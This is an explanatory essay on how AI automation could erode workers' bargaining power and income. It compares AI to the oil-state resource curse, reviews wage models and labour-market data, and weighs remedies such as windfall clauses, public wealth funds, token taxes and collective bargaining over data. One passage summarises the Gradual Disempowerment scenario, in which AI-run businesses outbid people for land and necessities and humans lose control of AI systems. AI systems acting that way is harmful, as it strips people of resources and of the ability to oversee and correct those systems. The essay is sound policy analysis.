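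Being needed doesn't by itself give people bargaining power or a share of the gains. Enslaved people grew most of the cotton in the American South and had no political rights, because their owners could use force to stop them from leaving or organising. When the Black Death made workers scarce, English peasants gained higher pay and more freedom, but lords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land.

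### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025), a series of essays, that AI could cause something like the "resource curse" in rich countries. The resource curse is the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have worse governments. A ruler who can sell oil abroad doesn't need taxpayers, and so gains little from spending money on schools. Drago and Laine think AI that could do people's jobs would leave both companies and governments with little reason to invest in people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil states still need people to run the wells and ministries, and know the oil will run out.

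Oil wealth doesn't always leave people poor. In "From Rents to Welfare" (2023), Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with long-serving autocrats and similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers tend to spend on welfare when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had fought against a long rebellion in Dhofar province. AI surveillance and machine soldiers would reduce that fear.

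Norway did better still. It put its oil income into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil, so Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it quickly. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries the essays contrast, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to reveal what institutions achieved. Norway is also an incomplete test because oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still needs most Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

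Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over more than a century and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more autocratic. "The Big Oil Change" (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that oil began to protect autocrats only after the 1970s, when governments took over the profits from foreign companies. If that is right, oil's political effect depends on who collects the money. A government that taxed AI heavily could pay for generous benefits, but it would also gain the kind of income that made oil-rich autocrats harder to remove.

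### A richer state that needs workers less

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year and workers receive 60% of it. The government taxes wages at 25% and capital income, such as profits and rents, at 15%. AI then doubles output, while workers' share falls to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages (25%) | 15 | 10 |
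| Tax on capital income (15%) | 6 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 21 | 34 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 71% | 29% |

The government has 62% more to spend, and it now depends mainly on the owners of capital for revenue. A strike that stopped half of all wages for a year would once have cost it more than a third of its revenue. Now the same strike would cost it about 15%, even if it didn't disrupt the machines enough to reduce profits.

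Workers' pay after tax has fallen from 45 to 30. If the government gave workers all 13 units of its extra revenue, they would have 43. Raising the tax on capital income from 15% to a little over 16% would cover the remaining 2. To double workers' income along with output, the government would need a capital tax of about 44%, assuming that owners didn't invest less or move abroad. So the country could easily afford to protect its workers from loss, but owners would fight hard against the tax needed to share the growth equally, and by then the government would need them more than it needed the workers.

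### Could everyone lose influence?

Kulveit and colleagues go further than Drago and Laine in thinking that the owners could lose control too. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes two ways people keep institutions working for them. People vote, boycott and choose what to buy, and they also influence institutions simply by taking part in them. The researchers think this second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output, for example, so companies mostly make things people want. If people lost their wages, they would have much less money to spend, and companies might turn to serving other AI-run businesses.

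In the milder outcome the researchers describe, people would live well on dividends or benefits while AI systems made most economic decisions. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until ordinary households couldn't afford necessities, even in a booming economy. Two existing pressures could push countries toward these outcomes. Employers pay payroll taxes and obey safety rules when they hire people, but have few such duties when they use AI. Students and companies may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would leave people less able to compete with it.

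*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes posted online in reply, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that everyone would lose power. By default, people own the machines and so receive the income from them. If AI systems could earn money of their own, governments could tax away more than half of it. The leaders of a few countries and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and these leaders would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. The writer guesses that everyone losing control of well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

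This is a good reply for presidents and large shareholders, but it offers little to anyone else. The writer agrees that losing wages would concentrate economic power in a small fraction of people, and that governments could lose their reason to serve the rest.

Voting may offer more hope. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives who regulate and tax AI. The political influence of pensioners is evidence for this view. They do little paid work and can't strike, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. But these societies still need workers, many of whom have their own reasons to protect pensions, since their parents draw one and they expect to as well. Nobody knows whether votes would have as much influence if governments needed hardly anyone's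 work.

People might also stop the process before it finished. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Large job losses could bring strikes, bans and new governments long before AI could do everything. A backlash would be most effective while companies still needed many workers.

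### When AI raises wages and when it lowers them

Economists expect AI to raise pay as long as production can't go ahead without people. Suppose making a product takes ten tasks of one hour each, and it sells for $300. A worker who does all ten can earn up to $30 an hour. AI then takes over nine of the tasks at almost no cost, and competition brings the price down to $100. The worker now finishes one product an hour and can earn up to $100 an hour, provided customers want ten times as many products. If they don't, most of the workers will have to look for other work. Once AI can do the tenth task for $2, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $2 for it.

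In this example, wages peak just before they collapse. "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, finds a similar pattern. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that automation moves up the ranking over time. Wages can keep rising if there is no upper limit to the complexity of tasks and human work includes enough very complex ones. If there is a limit, wages collapse as automation approaches it, and they can start to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in new machines and buildings. Rising pay in the early years of AI would therefore be poor evidence about pay in later years.

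In "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, people could still have jobs, but their pay would approach the cost of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Redwood Research estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on certain long tasks. As a rough illustration, if that ratio applied to all work, someone earning $40 an hour would end up with about $1.20. Many things would be much cheaper by then, but land might not be.

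Many people would pay more for a human teacher, priest or musician, and those jobs could last indefinitely. They would provide an income but much less political leverage, because a strike by musicians, for example, wouldn't stop essential services such as trains. In the years before full automation, leverage could pass to a small number of people in bottleneck jobs. Electricians who connect data centres, for example, might win very large gains from a strike that most other workers couldn't attempt.

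### What the labour market shows so far

By mid-2026, AI hadn't caused mass unemployment in the United States, but young people in some occupations were finding fewer jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

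The 19% is the gap between two groups, not a fall in employment. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. If both groups had started with 100 workers, they would have finished with 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist with their work. Young workers lost the most ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on skills learned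 through practice. If employers stop hiring beginners, it is unclear where the next generation of experienced workers will come from.

Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. David Deming of Harvard says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he suspects remote work is the cause. The New York Fed found that companies are less willing to hire new graduates into jobs people can do from home. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that graduates' advantage in employment had been shrinking since the 2010s, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI.

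Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answer some of these objections. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and account for remote work and higher interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. A general slowdown could also have hurt all young workers while AI hurt some of them more. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before people used generative AI widely, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than their payroll data. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. AI probably contributed, but nobody can yet say how much.

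Early figures might also make AI look worse for employment than it turns out to be. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It uses American business records from 1978 onwards to track the jobs that successive groups of new firms added, often long after older firms had started to automate. People who lose their jobs in the meantime still need an income, and AI might be able to do many of the new jobs too.

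The labour share, a broader measure, fell in American business from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It then fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 53.0% for the third quarter and also calls it the lowest since 1947, which makes sense only if the Bureau had revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

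Most of this decline happened before AI chatbots were available. *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (Daily Sabah, 2026) attributes it to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent causes. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), economist Gregory Daco says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Workers were still getting better off on average, with hourly pay rising 1.0% more than prices in the year to the third quarter, while productivity rose 2.1%. So far, the figures fit a long decline in workers' bargaining position better than a sudden shock from AI. If AI does start to replace workers on a large scale, they will already be bargaining from a weaker position than their grandparents did.

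### Ways to share the gains

Several proposals would give people who lose their wages another source of income, but they would do much less to replace the influence people had through their work.

| Proposal | Effect on income | Effect on people's say | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall commitment by developers | None until profits are enormous, then large | Very little | The company, unless a contract binds it |
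| Public wealth fund | Small at first, larger if AI companies keep growing | Depends on who votes with the shares | The legislature |
| Tax on capital or on AI use | Could raise the most money soonest | Little, and the state comes to rely on AI companies | The legislature |
| Collective bargaining over data | Modest, and mainly for people who produce information | Some, while developers need new data | Either side |

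**Windfall commitments.** "The Windfall Clause" (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay. In the paper's example, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with yearly profits of $2.2 trillion, about 2% of world output and far more than any developer earns yet, would owe about $230 billion, or $28 for each person on Earth if shared equally.

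OpenAI's history shows why the promise needs to be binding. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its charity. Its 2025 restructuring removed the caps and instead gave the charity shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The charity may gain a lot from this, but the only people outside the company who could insist on the original terms were the state officials who supervise charities.

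**Public wealth funds.** Alaska has run one, the Permanent Fund, since 1976. The state's constitution sends it at least a quarter of Alaska's oil and mineral royalties. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payments didn't reduce overall employment.

Some heads of AI companies have proposed similar funds. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), Sam Altman suggested that large companies should hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year, to be divided among all American adults. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.3 trillion, one year's levy would be about $32 billion, or roughly $120 per adult. After ten years, the public would own about 22% of the company if nobody sold. OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" (2026) also called for a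 public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, but left open how to pay for it.

A fund that could replace wages would have to be very large. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. A fund that spends 4% of its value annually would need $80 trillion to cover that, roughly the value of all the companies on American stock exchanges. Such payments are realistic only if AI makes the economy much larger, and the fund would have to buy its shares before most of that growth happens.

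**Taxes on capital and on AI use.** Governments could collect these taxes without waiting for a fund to grow. The main difficulty is that companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes. More than 140 governments have supported a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions, and most leading AI developers are American.

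*Position*, a 2026 paper on "token taxes", proposes taxing the text that AI models process. Companies would find this tax harder to avoid by moving profits, since a country could tax use by its own residents. But it would raise prices for customers and could miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines. A 10% tax on all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $1.7 billion, or $5 per American. The paper recommends that legislatures pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates this danger by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

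In "Public Finance in the Age of AI", Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect governments to rely first on taxing what people consume as wages shrink. Later, if AI systems consumed a large part of output, governments would have to tax the systems directly. Taxing them too heavily at the start would leave less to reinvest, and so less to tax later.

**Collective bargaining over data.** Developers keep needing new material to train their models. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users negotiate over this material together. Trusted organisations would represent large groups of them and bargain over how the data is used as well as payment. One journalist who withholds her articles makes no difference to a model, but the model would soon be out of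 date if most newspapers withheld theirs. Governments would have to confirm that such bargaining doesn't break antitrust law.

This is the only one of the four proposals that gives people something to withhold. However, developers have already trained on most of the internet, and the law may not stop them from doing it again. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so a developer could have bought one copy of each book and trained on it without negotiating with the author. Data producers would also lose their leverage if AI became good at research and reporting, for the same reason workers would.

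### When the payer can stop paying

Alaskans learned in 2016 that their dividend depended on the governor. Oil prices had fallen and the state was short of money, so Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the payment from around $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year and that the governor can veto it. Voters were furious, and Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018. His successor won after promising to restore full payments, but the legislature has usually approved much less than the old formula would give. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

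Kulveit and colleagues see a deeper problem with relying on a government for income. Officials need the public when it pays most of the taxes. If people instead live on payments from the state, officials can threaten to stop the payments, and people have little to threaten in return. By Dahl's test, the government then has power over them even if it never makes the threat. A critic of the government might keep quiet because her family has no other income. A developer that provided the income would have the same power.

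Governments don't always dare to cut payments that they have a legal right to cut. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to their Social Security pensions, so Congress can reduce them. But when George W. Bush tried in 2005 to move part of the pensions into private accounts, his own party controlled Congress and never brought the plan to a vote. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans more politically active by giving them time, money and a reason to pay attention. Payments from AI could make everyone else more active in the same way, and people could spend some of the money on unions, newspapers and campaigns.

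A payment can therefore help people gain power, but they keep the payment only if they can punish whoever stops it. Pensioners can do so because elections are fair and officials carry out the results. If AI systems replaced many of those officials, the safety of everyone's income would depend on who controlled the systems.

Some ways of paying people would also give them more control. Shares in people's own names are harder to take away than a yearly grant, because courts protect property and owners can sell their shares. But shares give people little control at companies where founders hold most of the votes, as they do on key matters at Anthropic. If a public fund held the shares and a president appointed its managers, the fund's votes would give the president more power over AI companies. Citizens could instead elect the managers or vote the shares themselves.

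*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* summarises Drago and Laine's remedies as preventing AI catastrophes, spreading AI tools so that individuals stay productive, and making institutions more democratic. The essay finds their democratic proposals too cautious and recommends permanent citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. A cleaner with no savings would have the same chance of a seat as a banker, which makes assemblies attractive if work no longer gives people influence. But politicians can ignore what assemblies propose. Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without a filter" and later dropped or weakened many of them.

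*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of this until later, because a slow change gives people time to understand it and better AI could help them respond. Waiting is sensible for tax rates, which legislatures can adjust every year as they learn how far wages have fallen. But it is risky to delay granting voting shares or writing constitutional rules on who runs a public fund, because the companies and governments that would have to grant those rights still need workers and taxpayers today and may not need them later.
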